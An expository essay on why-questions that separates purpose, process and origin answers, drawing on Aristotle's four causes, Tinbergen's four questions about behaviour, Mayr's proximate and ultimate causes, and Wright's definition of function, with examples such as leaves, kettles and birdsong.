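# The ambiguity of why-questions between purpose, process and origin

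## What a why-question leaves open

Someone who asks a why-question wants an explanation of some fact, which philosophers call the explanandum. The word "why" does not settle what kind of explanation would do. In *Why Things Happen*, Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues (2005) collected 590 questions that preschool children in California had asked their parents, including "Why do trees have leaves?" That question has at least three true answers: trees have leaves to capture light, because cells in their buds divide and expand, and because leaves evolved long ago in plants that originally had none.

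A parent could give any of these three answers and be right. The answers differ in meaning, and botanists support each with a different kind of evidence.

The evidence for light is mostly about shape. A leaf is a thin, flat sheet that stops growing at a certain size, and *Morphogenesis of moss leaf-like organs through variations in deeply shared developmental principles* (Lin, Collet and colleagues, 2026) describes both features as key adaptations for catching light. *Growth-rate coordination across the width of a leaf preserves its flatness* (Harline, Lane and colleagues, 2026) points out that flatness also suits gas exchange, the movement of carbon dioxide and oxygen in and out of the leaf.

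Electron microscope images in *Single-cell RNA sequencing of shoot apex* show that the tip of a white poplar shoot holds a small patch of tiny, crowded cells wrapped in about five layers of young leaves. A leaf begins as a few cells from such a patch. Harline's team followed the first leaves of thale cress, a small weed that is a standard laboratory plant, every day from the third to the eighth day after sowing. Growth slowed first at the tip of the leaf, and the slowdown then spread towards the base. On day eight the leaf still had to increase its area about 400-fold.

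The evidence for how leaves evolved comes from fossils and family trees. The fossils suggest that the ancestors of land plants were leafless, forking stems, according to Nakayama (2024), in *Leaf form diversity and evolution*. *Development and genetics in the evolution of land plant body plans* counts five or more independent origins of leaves, including the leaf-like organs of mosses and liverworts. How a branch turned into a leaf is much less certain. In the best-known account, the telome theory, some branches outgrew others, the smaller ones settled into a single plane, and tissue then filled the gaps between them like the webbing of a duck's foot. Fossils show the first two steps, but nobody has found a clear case of the third, and Nakayama considers the theory unproven.

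### Three readings of "why"

Each of these answers fits a different reading of the question. On the purpose reading, the asker wants to know what something is for, or what someone was trying to achieve by doing it. On the process reading, they want to know how it works, or what is causing it now. On the origin reading, they want to know how it came to exist or to be as it is.

A teleological explanation, which psychologists also call a functional explanation, cites a purpose, function or goal. *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2006) gives the examples that people have hearts because hearts pump blood, and that they have telephones for communication. A mechanistic explanation cites parts and causes and how they work.

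"Mechanistic" is an ambiguous label because many experimenters use it for both the process reading (how a thing works) and the origin reading (how it formed). In *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, Joo, Yousif and Keil use the leaves question as an example of an ambiguous "why". They list two meanings, how the leaves grew on the tree and what purpose they serve, but do not mention evolution. In a later paper, *What is a 'mechanism'?* (2021), they split the mechanistic category in two. The first kind of explanation describes parts that are at work while the thing happens, such as the motor that turns a gear and moves the hands of a ticking clock. The second describes a chain of past events, such as a river wearing away rock to form the Grand Canyon.

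Joo and colleagues group a tree's growing of its leaves with the canyon, whereas the bud answer above went under process. Both placements are defensible, and the choice matters little as long as it is clear which fact needs explaining. If the question is about one particular leaf in August, its cells finished dividing long ago, so its growth is history, like the erosion of the canyon. If the question is about trees in general, which put out new leaves every year, growth in the bud is what keeps the fact true. Joo and colleagues also note that an animal's body parts have two origin stories, one running from embryo to adult and the other through evolution. The same is true of leaves.

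### The kettle

The same point holds for artifacts. Christianity Today's *God's Dice or God's Purpose* (1972) uses the example of explaining why a kettle on a gas stove is boiling. One can reply that somebody lit the gas with a match (origin), that the flame is heating the water (process), or that somebody wants a cup of coffee (purpose). The article groups the match, the flame and the rising temperature into one causal chain, treats the wish for coffee as a separate explanation, and calls each explanation true and complete in itself.

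The question "Why is the water boiling?" can be answered "because the gas is lit" or "because someone wants coffee", and both answers can be true. One test of whether two answers compete is to suppose that one is correct and see whether the other becomes harder to believe. Learning that the gas is lit gives nobody a reason to doubt that someone wants coffee, and if anything makes it more likely.

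"Complete in itself" needs qualifying. A physicist who traces all the energy from the flame into the water can fully explain the boiling without mentioning anyone's wishes. But a wish appears one step before the match in the causal chain, since the person struck the match because she wanted coffee. Her purpose is therefore part of the history of the boiling kettle, and this matters a good deal for why-questions about rocks.

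### How a false dispute starts

Suppose one person says that trees have leaves to catch light, and another replies, "No, they have leaves because cells in the bud divide." The second person is wrong only in saying "no", because the two are answering different questions and each could accept everything the other believes about trees.

Nobody falls for this over a kettle. It is easier to fall for with living things, and a question can even invite it. The psychologist Frank Keil once told children about two people discussing why plants are green, in an experiment that Lombrozo and Carey describe. One of the two thinks that being green is better for the plants and helps there be more of them. The other thinks that tiny parts inside the plants mix together to give the colour. The children had to choose the better reason. It looks like a quarrel with a winner, but a botanist could sign both statements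 with minor corrections. (The useful thing, strictly, is the green pigment chlorophyll, which absorbs light. Whether the colour itself does a plant any good is another matter.)

Two people who give different answers to a why-question can clear up the ambiguity by each restating the question without "why". Suppose one meant "what are leaves for?" and the other meant "how do leaves form?" If each accepts the other's answer to the other's question, they don't disagree about leaves, though they may still disagree about which question is worth asking. Joo and colleagues observe that a child who meets a microwave oven for the first time gains far more from learning its purpose than from learning its inner workings. The answer about purpose is therefore more useful to the child, but no truer than the answer about inner workings.

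The wording of a why-question and the alternatives the asker has in mind usually determine which reading a listener adopts. "How" and "what for" are narrower than "why". Someone who wonders why trees have leaves rather than bare green stems needs a different reply from someone who wonders why they have leaves in May rather than in January. In the theory of such cases, the set of alternatives is called the contrast class, and the kind of link that an answer must cite is called the relevance relation.

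Without that help, a plain "why" is often ambiguous. Most of the children's questions in the California study could have been about either cause or purpose. Even for artifacts, where one might expect children to ask outright what a thing is for, 41% of questions were ambiguous, 26% were clearly about causes and only 5% were clearly about purpose. The researchers deliberately defined ambiguity broadly, and their coders ignored both the topic and the parent's reply. "Why did she die?" therefore counted as ambiguous, since a child might conceivably expect to hear that she died so that she could join her sister in heaven, where an adult would expect to hear about cancer or a car. The figures therefore measure the ambiguity of the wording alone, and are weak evidence of how often parents were unsure what a child meant.

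### Answers that do compete

A why-question can be read in several ways, but an answer to it can still be wrong. The clearest conflicts are between two answers on the same reading. Aristotle thought that plants have leaves to shade their fruit. A leaf can shade fruit and catch light at once, but these are rival accounts of what leaves in general are for. Aristotle's account fails because ferns have leaves and never bear fruit.

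Answers to different readings of a why-question can also conflict. Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, asked schoolchildren and adults to choose between two explanations of why rocks were pointy: bits of stuff had piled up over a long time, or the rocks were pointy "so that animals wouldn't sit on them and smash them". The first explanation is about origin and the second about purpose. Unlike with the match and the coffee, however, nearly anyone with a scientific education will take the first as a reason to reject the second.

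People are right to reject the explanation that a rock is sharp "so that" animals will keep off. The rock's shape may well have that effect, but "so that" means the effect helps to explain why the rock has that shape. Lombrozo and Carey found that adults hold purpose explanations to roughly this standard, accepting one only where the function had played some part in bringing the thing about. Someone lit the flame under the kettle because they wanted coffee. Plants whose organs caught more light tended to leave more descendants, so catching light is part of how today's trees came to have leaves. The rock's history has no such step, because sediment piles up in the same way whether or not anything is about to sit on it.

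A purpose answer implies a claim about origins, so facts about origins can show it to be false. This is why Kelemen can allow that a point on an animal might be there for protection while a point on a rock is the purposeless result of something like erosion. Similarly, rivers make fields fertile but do not exist to do so. The wording of an answer does little to reveal this difference. Keil's two speakers say nearly the same things about an emerald as they do about a plant. A botanist could accept both statements about the plant, but the purpose statement about the emerald is false, because being green does nothing to bring about more emeralds.

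One way to give the rock a purpose is to suppose that somebody designed it. If God wanted the rock to be pointy, the piling-up of sediment could have been the means, just as the flame is the means to the coffee. Christianity Today uses the kettle to make this kind of argument against the biologist Jacques Monod, who claimed that there cannot be a plan in the universe. The argument does show that a full causal history of the universe would not by itself rule out a plan, but the kettle example doesn't support the belief that there is one. People believe in the purpose in the kitchen because they have evidence for it, such as being able to ask the person there whether she wants coffee. A believer and an atheist who argue over what rocks are for disagree about whether a designer exists, and distinguishing the readings of a why-question will not resolve that disagreement.

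Not everything about a living thing has a purpose. Harline and colleagues compared normal thale cress with a mutant called *jagged and wavy*, whose leaves curl and ripple. The mutant makes too much of a small RNA molecule that suppresses certain proteins, and the shortage of those proteins makes the leaf mature late. The leaf then grows unevenly across its width, which causes it to buckle. This is a good answer to why the leaf is wavy if the question is about process, but the ripples have no purpose.

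## Aristotle's four causes as four answers to "why"

Greek philosophers were already arguing about which answer to a why-question is the real one. In Plato's *Phaedo* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates describes his disappointment with a book by Anaxagoras, who claimed that mind arranges everything. Socrates expected him to explain why it is best for the earth to be flat, or round, or at the centre. Instead, Anaxagoras gave air, ether and water as causes.

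Socrates compares Anaxagoras to someone who says Socrates is sitting in prison because his bones are hard and have joints, and his sinews tighten and relax, so his legs bend. Socrates says he is there because the Athenians decided it was best to condemn him, and he decided it was best to stay and take the penalty. If he had thought it better to run, he says, his bones and sinews would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago.

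The argument depends on the remark about Megara. Socrates would have had the same bones whether he stayed or fled, so they cannot explain why he is in Athens instead of Megara. They do explain how a man can sit with his legs bent, but that is a process answer to a different question. Socrates agrees that without a body he could not have done what he thought right, but he refuses to call the body a cause and treats it as a necessary condition of the real cause. His preferred answer combines origin and purpose, since the verdict is part of how he came to be in prison and doing what is right is his purpose in staying there.

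### The four causes

Plato's pupil Aristotle used the word "cause" far more freely in *Physics* (about 350 BC). He writes that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it, and he distinguishes four kinds of answer to that question. The usual illustration is a bronze statue, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* discusses in detail. The names in brackets are labels introduced after Aristotle.

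| Cause | Definition | For a bronze statue | Another example from *Physics* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter (material cause) | what a thing comes to be out of, and which persists in it | the bronze | the silver of a bowl |
| Form (formal cause) | what the thing is, as its definition would state it | the statue's shape | the ratio 2:1, for the octave |
| Source of change (efficient cause) | what first sets off a change or brings it to rest | the art of bronze-casting | a father, for his child |
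| End (final cause) | that for the sake of which something is done or exists | the finished statue, for each step of the casting | health, for taking a walk |

For Aristotle, the source of change is the art of casting rather than the artist. According to the encyclopedia, this is because the artist's skill accounts for the bronze becoming a statue. The artist may also be pale or musical, but "a pale man made it" doesn't explain the statue even if it is true, and Aristotle classes such descriptions as merely incidental causes.

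The end depends on what needs explaining. The artist prepares the mould and pours the metal for the sake of the statue. The statue itself may exist to commemorate a victory, which is the end Stein gives in *Causation and Explanation in Aristotle* (2011). Stein also warns that the statue example makes form look too simple. Form is much broader than shape, and includes the ratio between two notes, the constitution of a state and the soul of an animal.

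Later in the same book of *Physics*, Aristotle remarks that there are as many causes as there are things that fall under the question "why". One of his examples is "Why did they go to war?", which can be answered by saying that there had been a raid or that they wanted to rule. Both answers may be true of the same war, like the match and the coffee in the kettle example. They can also compete, since a historian who thinks the invaders wanted an empire all along will call the raid a pretext.

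Not every fact has all four causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle held that a lunar eclipse has no purpose and, strictly speaking, no matter.

Aristotle never argues for there being four causes. Hennig (2009) offers a rationale in *The Four Causes*, while allowing that Aristotle may not have reached the scheme this way. Asking what a thing comes from and what it turns into gives its matter and its form, and asking the same about a change gives its source and its end.

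### "Cause" or "because"

Calling bronze a cause of a statue sounds strange in English, and calling the statue's shape a cause sounds stranger. The Greek word is *aitia*, and translators disagree about how to translate it. In his translation of Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, a work on scientific proof, Jonathan Barnes uses "explanation" where older translators used "cause".

Hocutt (1974), in *Aristotle's Four Becauses*, builds on an earlier paper by Gregory Vlastos to make the case for translating Aristotle's *aitia* as "because" or "explanation" rather than "cause". In English, they argue, a cause produces an effect. If Aristotle meant "cause" in this sense, he would be making the absurd claims that bronze produces the statue's weight as a sculptor produces the statue, and that health, which does not exist yet, produces the walk meant to bring it about. "The statue is heavy because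 it is bronze" avoids this absurdity.

Hocutt concludes that the question "Why?" is "systematically ambiguous" and illustrates this with the death of Socrates. Socrates died because he drank hemlock (source of change), because he was human and therefore mortal (form), and because he was living flesh (matter). His death also made his enemies happy (end).

This translation works least well for ends, as Hocutt admits. A man who walks to the corner to post a letter will say that he went because he *wanted* to post it. But the wanting came before the walk and started it, so it is a source of change. To name the end itself, an English speaker needs "in order to" or "for the sake of".

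Stein raises a different objection, that bronze, builders and goals are not pieces of language, and people can use them to explain a statue only because they are connected to its existence. He takes the real dispute to be whether Aristotle was sorting relations in the world or ways of explaining. If Aristotle was sorting ways of explaining, there may be only one kind of causing, which people cite in four ways, and saying what teeth are for need not add anything to an account of how they grow. If he was sorting relations in the world, an account of how teeth grow that leaves out what they are for misses a real feature of teeth.

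How Aristotle arrived at the four causes affects whether his account is evidence that "why" is ambiguous. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2024) reports that in a later book Stein traces the four causes to Aristotle's thinking about causation rather than to an analysis of why-questions. On that view there are several kinds of cause, and "why" might be a single question that any of them can answer. Aristotle's remark that the causes are as many as the things under "why" fits either reading, because it matches the two lists in number without showing which came first.

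### One fact with two answers

Aristotle thought that a single fact could have two of the four answers. His example in *Posterior Analytics* is a lantern. Light shines through its sides because light consists of particles smaller than the pores in the sides, and smaller things necessarily pass through larger holes. It also shines through to save us from stumbling.

Aristotle says he is only assuming this theory of light. The theory is wrong, but the two answers are just as compatible if modern optics replaces the pores. The answers are also connected, because whoever made the lantern chose sides that let light through so that people could see where they were going.

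Thunder is a harder case than the lantern, because a lantern has a maker, while it is unclear whether anyone makes thunder for a purpose. Aristotle supposes that thunder is the hiss and roar of fire going out in the clouds, and adds the Pythagoreans' idea that it is also a threat, meant to terrify the dead in Tartarus. A threat needs somebody to make it, so if nobody is threatening the dead, the purpose answer is false, like the one about pointy rocks. Aristotle does not commit himself to the Pythagorean view and puts the example as an "if", though he then says that there are very many such double cases, mostly in nature.

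The same chapter shows how a purpose answer can depend on a process. People walk after supper for the sake of their health, and Aristotle says walking helps by stopping food from rising to the mouth of the stomach. If walking didn't do this, people could still walk for the sake of their health, but it wouldn't help.

### Teeth and rain

Teeth have no maker with a purpose, as a lantern does, so Aristotle needed an argument that they have an end at all. He gives one in *Physics*, after setting out the opposing case. On that view, rain does not fall in order to make corn grow. Vapour rises, cools, turns to water and comes down, and the corn happens to benefit. Rain may also rot a man's crop on the threshing floor, and nobody thinks that it fell for that. Likewise, the front teeth may come up sharp and the back ones broad by necessity. Animals whose parts happened to suit them survived, and the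 others perished, like the "man-faced ox-progeny" in the theory of the earlier philosopher Empedocles.

Aristotle's reply goes roughly as follows.

1. Teeth and similar parts come about either by coincidence or for the sake of something.
2. They come about in the same way always or for the most part.
3. Nothing that comes about by coincidence does so always or for the most part. (People call frequent rain a coincidence in summer, but not in winter.)
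4. So teeth come about for the sake of something.
5. Teeth come about by nature, as the opponent agrees.
6. So some things in nature come about for the sake of something.

The main objection is that this begs the question. Scharle (2015), in *Man from man but not bed from bed*, explains how the opponent would respond. If premise 2 is about the whole of time, he will deny it, because he thinks there were once many badly assembled creatures. If it is only about animals today, he will deny premise 3, because he argues that a coincidence can become the rule once the badly assembled creatures have died. Some scholars accept the objection. Scharle cites John Cooper, who thinks the argument relies on Aristotle's belief that species have always existed. She thinks Aristotle can do better by starting from winter rain, which both sides agree is no coincidence.

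The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the argument as a challenge, not a proof. Teeth regularly grow in a way that suits the animal's needs, and calling this a coincidence doesn't explain why it is regular. That seems fair, because the opponent explains why animals with useful teeth survived but not why their young have the same teeth. Inheritance can explain this. If ancestors with sharp front teeth ate better and passed those teeth on, the match is no coincidence, but nothing had to aim at it. Modern theories of function build on this idea.

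Premise 1 is also doubtful as a general rule. Aristotle held that bile is a necessary by-product of the liver, and is neither a coincidence nor for the sake of anything. Scharle therefore limits the premise to cases like teeth, which both sides agree at least look purposeful. The ripples in the mutant thale cress's leaves are a modern example of a by-product like bile.

Scholars also disagree about whether Aristotle thought rain has an end. Most now think he meant that winter rain makes the corn grow for a purpose. Scharle finds this an odd thing to say to an opponent who had just offered rain and corn as an obvious case of coincidence. She thinks Aristotle believed water has its own end, unrelated to crops.

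### How the causes match the three readings

The end is close to the purpose reading, if a purpose need not be somebody's intention. Aristotle calls it absurd to deny a purpose just because nobody sees the agent deliberating. He also did not believe in a god who designed the world, as Hladký and Havlíček (2013) stress in *Was Tinbergen an Aristotelian*. On their account, each living thing has aims that come from its own nature.

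The source of change covers both process and origin. A father is the source of his child even after he dies, so he is part of an origin answer. A builder at work is the source of the house he is building. This is a process answer because, as Aristotle notes, causes actually at work start and stop at the same time as their effects. In the kettle example, the match and the flame would both be sources of change.

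Matter belongs with process, but the fit is imperfect, since "Because it is bronze" explains why a statue is heavy without describing anything that happens. Aristotle also gives matter a lower rank. He says that a wall cannot come to be without stones and timber but is not due to them "except as its material cause", because it exists to shelter and protect things. Socrates said nearly the same about his bones and sinews, but Aristotle still calls the material a cause.

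Form has no clear place among the three readings. The angle in a semicircle is a right angle because it is half of two right angles, and that explanation involves no purpose, process or origin. Outside mathematics, form tends to merge with one of the other causes. An eclipse is the moon's loss of light when the earth screens it. The screening is also why the eclipse happens, so the form here is a process answer, and Aristotle concludes that what a thing is and why it is are the same. In living things, form is closer to purpose. Hennig takes the form of a young beaver to be the mature beaver that it naturally becomes.

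Answers that cite form can be empty. Hocutt recalls the doctor in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "soporific virtue", which only means that it puts people to sleep. Hocutt defends such answers as placeholders until somebody works out the chemistry.

Aristotle's four causes do not include evolution. Hladký and Havlíček, who compare them with the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour, pair form with evolution because descendants inherit their form from their ancestors. But they acknowledge that species never change in Aristotle's account. An Aristotelian would trace a tree's leaves to its parent tree, and then to that tree's parent, but would never reach a leafless plant.

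## Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour

The theory of evolution gave biologists a kind of explanation that Aristotle did not have, and some of them mistook it for a rival to the explanations they already used. Early writers explained that tadpoles grow legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that J. F. Gudernatsch had fed thyroid gland to very young tadpoles, which cannot live on land, and made them grow legs. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, quotes Loeb to illustrate the "heated arguments" that biologists could have avoided had they noticed they were discussing different causes.

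A substance from the thyroid starts the growth of legs in each tadpole. Frogs have legs at all partly because legs helped their ancestors on land. Loeb's evidence refutes one possible version of the older view, that a tadpole's legs grow because it is about to need them, since a tadpole far too young to leave the water can have legs. But it is not evidence against the view that legs evolved for use on land.

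### Mayr's warbler

Mayr warned that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?" His own example was a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire, which started its migration south on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes:

- The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter.
- Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues. The screech owl nesting next to it has no such constitution and stays put.
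- It becomes ready to migrate once the days are shorter than a certain length.
- A mass of cold air arrived on 25 August with northerly winds.

Mayr said the proximate causes of the bird's migration were the shortening days and the cold air acting on its body. He called the lack of winter food and the bird's genetic constitution the ultimate causes, which natural selection had built into the species over thousands of generations. He thought biologists need to know both kinds of cause to fully understand almost anything in biology.

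The four causes do not all explain the same fact. The cold air explains why the bird left on the 25th rather than a few days later. The threat of starvation was just as real on the 24th, so it explains why warblers leave New Hampshire at all, but not the date.

"Ultimate" is also ambiguous. Mayr thought that evolutionary biologists who ask "why?" mean the historical "how come?", yet "it would starve if it stayed" sounds like an answer to "what for?". Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, argues that Mayr's two terms have come to blur two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between mechanism and adaptive function. He recommends giving up the term "ultimate cause". Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2013) pointed out that commentators on Mayr's distinction disagreed about it. Some took ultimate causation to be about function, while another thought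 Mayr's meaning was "firmly historical".

If a bird learned its song last summer, the learning is a historical cause of the song, but it is neither the song's function nor part of its evolution. Mayr's two categories have no obvious place for such learning.

### From three questions to four

The biologist Julian Huxley had already distinguished three aspects of any biological fact in 1942. As Hladký and Havlíček report, these were its physiological mechanism, its adaptive function and its evolutionary history. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen added a fourth, the development of the individual, in a paper on the aims and methods of ethology, the biological study of behaviour. His four questions can be put like this:

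- **Mechanism** (Tinbergen's "causation"): what inside and outside the animal makes the behaviour happen?
- **Development**, or ontogeny: how did the behaviour arise during the animal's life?
- **Survival value**, now often called function: how does the behaviour affect survival and reproduction?
- **Evolutionary history**, or phylogeny: how did the behaviour arise and change over the generations?

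Tinbergen wanted ethologists to give all four questions equal attention. Taborsky writes in *Tribute to Tinbergen* that at the time they mostly studied mechanism and, to some extent, development. Few thought that anyone could study survival value with serious experiments. Tinbergen had just done so with black-headed gulls, which carry broken eggshells away from the nest after a chick hatches. He and his colleagues laid out eggs with and without a broken shell nearby, and predators took more of the eggs with a shell nearby.

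### Why does a bird sing?

Birdsong is a good test of the scheme because biologists have worked on all four questions.

Day length is part of the mechanism behind song in many birds outside the tropics. Longer days in spring make a male's testes grow and release more testosterone, which acts on the brain and makes him sing more. In the 1970s Fernando Nottebohm and his colleagues traced the song of canaries to a chain of brain regions. Damage to one of these regions, now called HVC, left the birds unable to produce their normal song.

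The development of song often depends on learning. Peter Marler raised young white-crowned sparrows by hand and played recordings to some of them. Those that heard their own species' song between about 10 and 50 days of age sang a good copy of it months later, while those that heard no song sang abnormally as adults. Masakazu Konishi found that sparrows also sang abnormally if they had heard the right song but lost their hearing before they began to practise. A young sparrow therefore has to hear an adult's song, remember it, and hear itself practise in order to sing normally.

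To study the survival value of song, John Krebs removed male great tits from their territories in a wood near Oxford and put loudspeakers in some of the territories. New males were slower to move into territories where the speakers played great tit song than into those that were silent or where the speakers played a whistle. Song also attracts mates. Dag Eriksson and Lars Wallin put loudspeakers by some of their flycatcher nest boxes, and nearly all the females they caught had gone to boxes with song.

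The evolutionary history is harder to recover, since songs leave no fossils. Macmillan's *Tinbergen's Questions*, a chapter of a biology textbook, suggests that complex songs may have evolved from simpler calls that became more and more standardised. Biologists can also compare living species, as Karan Odom and her colleagues did in 2014. They found that females sing in 71% of the songbird species for which they had information, and concluded from the family tree that females of the common ancestor sang too. Biologists in Europe and North America had long treated song as a male behaviour. If Odom's team is right, the evolutionary question about species in which only males sing is why the females stopped.

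None of these answers gives a reason to doubt the others. A damaged HVC and a whistling loudspeaker are evidence about different things.

### What the table adds to "how" and "why"

*Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) arranges the questions in a two-by-two table. The rows are labelled proximate and evolutionary, and the columns "single form" and "sequence". Here is the same table in plainer words, with answers for birdsong.

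| | The trait as it is | How it came to be so |
|---|---|---|
| **The individual** | Mechanism: testosterone and brain regions such as HVC | Development: the young bird copies an adult and practises |
| **The lineage** | Survival value: song keeps rivals out and attracts mates | Evolutionary history: ancestors' calls became songs |

Mayr's distinction gives only the rows of the table. The columns separate, for example, the mechanism of a song from the learning that came before it. The origin reading of "why" covers both cells of the right-hand column, one for the animal's lifetime and one for its lineage. Joo and colleagues divided the origins of animals' body parts in the same way. The process reading corresponds to mechanism, and the purpose reading is closest to survival value.

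"How" and "why" are poor names for the rows. "How did birdsong evolve?" is a question about a lineage, and a why-question can have a proximate answer. In *Leveling with Tinbergen*, Bergman and Beehner give the example of why the chicken crossed the road. One can answer that her legs carried her, or that she had to get away from the farmer. They think this ambiguity makes the joke funny.

Getting away may be both what the chicken wanted and what helped chickens like her to survive. Tinbergen's question about survival value covers only the benefit. The animal's wants belong under mechanism, because they help to cause the behaviour. In another of Bergman and Beehner's examples, chimpanzees eat fruit because they find the sweet taste rewarding and because fruit provides energy. Both answers can be true even if a chimpanzee knows nothing about energy. In everyday speech, people use "what for?"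 to ask about either wants or benefits, and in humans the two often coincide, so it is easy to assume that an animal has the benefit of its behaviour in mind.

### Current use and past selection

Survival value does not fit neatly into a column about the trait as it is. Nesse phrases the question in the past tense, asking how variations in the trait have influenced fitness (roughly, success in leaving descendants). Krebs's experiment, however, measured what song does now.

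Patrick Bateson and Kevin Laland updated Tinbergen's scheme in 2013. They thought "survival value" was out of date, partly because reproduction matters as well as survival, and preferred "current utility". They also warned against inferring a trait's history from its current use. A trait may have spread because of one effect and be useful today because of another, and some useful behaviour comes from learning or culture rather than natural selection for that use.

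Nesse disliked the new term, "current utility". When he asked students about the current utility of noses, most of them mentioned holding up glasses. He wanted the question to be about the effects that helped to shape the trait, and holding up glasses did not help to shape the nose. Bateson and Laland replied that Tinbergen's own experiments tested present benefits, since those are what a biologist can measure directly.

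These are two separate questions, and philosophers disagree about which of them gives a trait's function. Macmillan mentions that a species' song could have first evolved to claim a territory but now serve to attract mates. Eriksson and Wallin's nest-box experiment could not rule this out. To find out what past selection favoured, biologists have to compare related species, which gives less direct evidence.

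### A dispute about height

Biologists still treat an answer to one of Tinbergen's questions as if it ruled out an answer to another. Bergman and Beehner discuss a 2020 paper by the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth on why men are, on average, taller than women. Oestrogens stop bones growing, and males take longer to produce enough of them, so males keep growing after females have stopped. Dunsworth concluded that it "seems unnecessary" to explain men's height by sexual selection, for instance by the advantage of size when males compete for mates.

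In two published replies, critics objected that hormones and sexual selection are answers to different questions. This objection is correct but limited. If larger males had more offspring, selection would favour any mechanism that made them larger, including a later end to bone growth. The role of hormones is therefore not evidence for or against sexual selection.

But Dunsworth may have meant the stronger claim that the difference in height is a by-product of how the sexes develop, with no advantage needed to explain it. That explanation would compete with sexual selection, just as erosion competes with the idea that a rock is pointy for protection. Bergman and Beehner test this version too. If development fixed the difference, it should be similar across related species. But females are the larger sex in some primates, while in others males are more than three times the size of females,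 and the differences closely follow the animals' mating systems, which is evidence against the by-product account. They add that the same comparisons support Dunsworth's main claim, since sexual selection on size seems to have become weaker in humans than in closely related primates.

### When the causes interact

A more general objection is that proximate and ultimate causes affect each other. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) argue that Mayr's warbler example makes his distinction look tidier than it is. Migrating birds do not change the seasons, so in this case the causes run one way, from the environment through selection to the bird.

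The peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred males with such tails, and the preference evolved because males' tails varied in ways associated with fitness. The preference is also part of the mechanism by which a peahen chooses a mate today, and her experience can modify it. Earthworms change the soil they live in, and the changed soil affects which worms do best.

Development can also steer evolution. If bodies produce some variations more readily than others, natural selection has more of those variations to work on. Laland and colleagues give the example of sticklebacks, small fish that colonised lakes formed after the last ice age. The way their pelvis develops may have helped separate populations evolve quickly in the same direction. If so, explaining why those fish have the pelvis they do requires facts about development, which Mayr's followers tended to leave out of evolutionary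 explanations.

Laland and colleagues accept that "how" and "why" questions need different, complementary answers, but they reject the further idea that an evolutionary explanation can never mention proximate processes. Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, reply that Laland and colleagues depend on Mayr's distinction to make their own case, and that existing theory already covered causes that run both ways. Laland and colleagues had granted that biologists recognise such causes in sexual selection, but they think biologists wrongly treat them as exceptions. Much of the remaining dispute is about how common these causes are, which is an empirical question rather than one about the meaning of "why".

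Two why-questions can be distinct even when the same kind of fact answers both. A peahen's preference explains why she mated with a particular male this morning, and the preferences of many generations of peahens explain why peacocks have such elaborate tails.

Taborsky makes a related criticism of Tinbergen's own list. Survival value helps drive evolution, so a question about evolution is already partly a question about survival value. Tinbergen knew this, and called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical". He later reduced it to two problems, what makes a behaviour happen and how its effects influence survival, and divided the first by time scale into mechanism, development and evolution. Bergman and Beehner adopt this version because research on genes and brains has made it hard to say where development stops and mechanism begins.

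Applying the distinction too quickly can also do harm. Some researchers partly explain cooperation in large human groups by imitation, teaching and the punishment of cheats. Stuart West and his colleagues accused them of mixing up "how" and "why", arguing that culture is only a proximate mechanism. The researchers replied that culture changes which behaviour is advantageous, and so changes what natural selection favours. If they are right, they were giving an evolutionary answer that West's team disagreed with, rather than confusing the two questions.

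Culture also blurs the line between development and evolution. Laland and colleagues note that biologists can count cultural change as either, and that Tinbergen's four questions do not settle which. White-crowned sparrows around San Francisco Bay sing in local dialects, which young birds learn from older ones. A particular sparrow sings its neighbourhood's dialect because it learned the song when it was young, which is an explanation about development. Explaining why the neighbourhood has that dialect means going back through many generations of birds copying one another, and the differences between dialects need not be genetic.

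## What a thing is for now and what it was made or selected for

People answer questions about a thing's origin by citing its purpose, and some of those answers are right. It is not obvious how a purpose could explain an origin, because causes come before their effects and a purpose seems to come afterwards. For example, pumping blood is supposed to explain why animals have hearts, but a heart cannot pump until it exists.

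If somebody designed the thing, the plan came first, as the wish for coffee came before the match that lit the gas.

When nobody designed a thing, what earlier things of the same kind did can help explain why it exists, as a designer's plan would. A mouse has a heart partly because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept those ancestors alive long enough to breed.

A purpose therefore explains why a thing exists only if the thing was made or selected for that purpose. People can later use the thing for something else, but the new use doesn't change why it exists. Even if everyone in the building agrees that an out-of-date dictionary is now a doorstop, it still exists because somebody once wanted to look up words.

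### Wright's two-part definition

The philosopher Larry Wright made the past part of the definition of a function in a 1973 article. According to Wright, the function of a thing X is to do Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A beating heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both are consequences of having a heart, so both satisfy the second condition. Only the pumping satisfies the first, because as far as anyone knows, an ancestor with a silent heart would have survived and reproduced just as well. The heart's function is therefore to pump blood, and the sound is a side effect.

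The definition does not mention minds, so it covers natural selection as well as design. Lombrozo and Carey add operant conditioning, in which an animal repeats a behaviour because of its past consequences. Training an AI model is arguably similar. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, says that much of the work of the next twenty years refined Wright's idea, including work by people who would have rejected that description.

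This account of function needed refining. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that springs a leak. The escaping gas knocks out the scientist who was about to mend the hose. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, and his being knocked out is a consequence of the leak, so both conditions hold. Yet nobody would say that the leak's function is to knock out scientists. Allowing only design, selection and similar processes to count would rule the case out, but then one has to say what makes a process similar.

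### A part's role in a system

Wright, like most earlier writers, assumed that people name a thing's function to explain why the thing is there. Cummins (1975) rejected this assumption in *Functional Analysis*. He thought that functions explain what the larger system that a thing belongs to can do.

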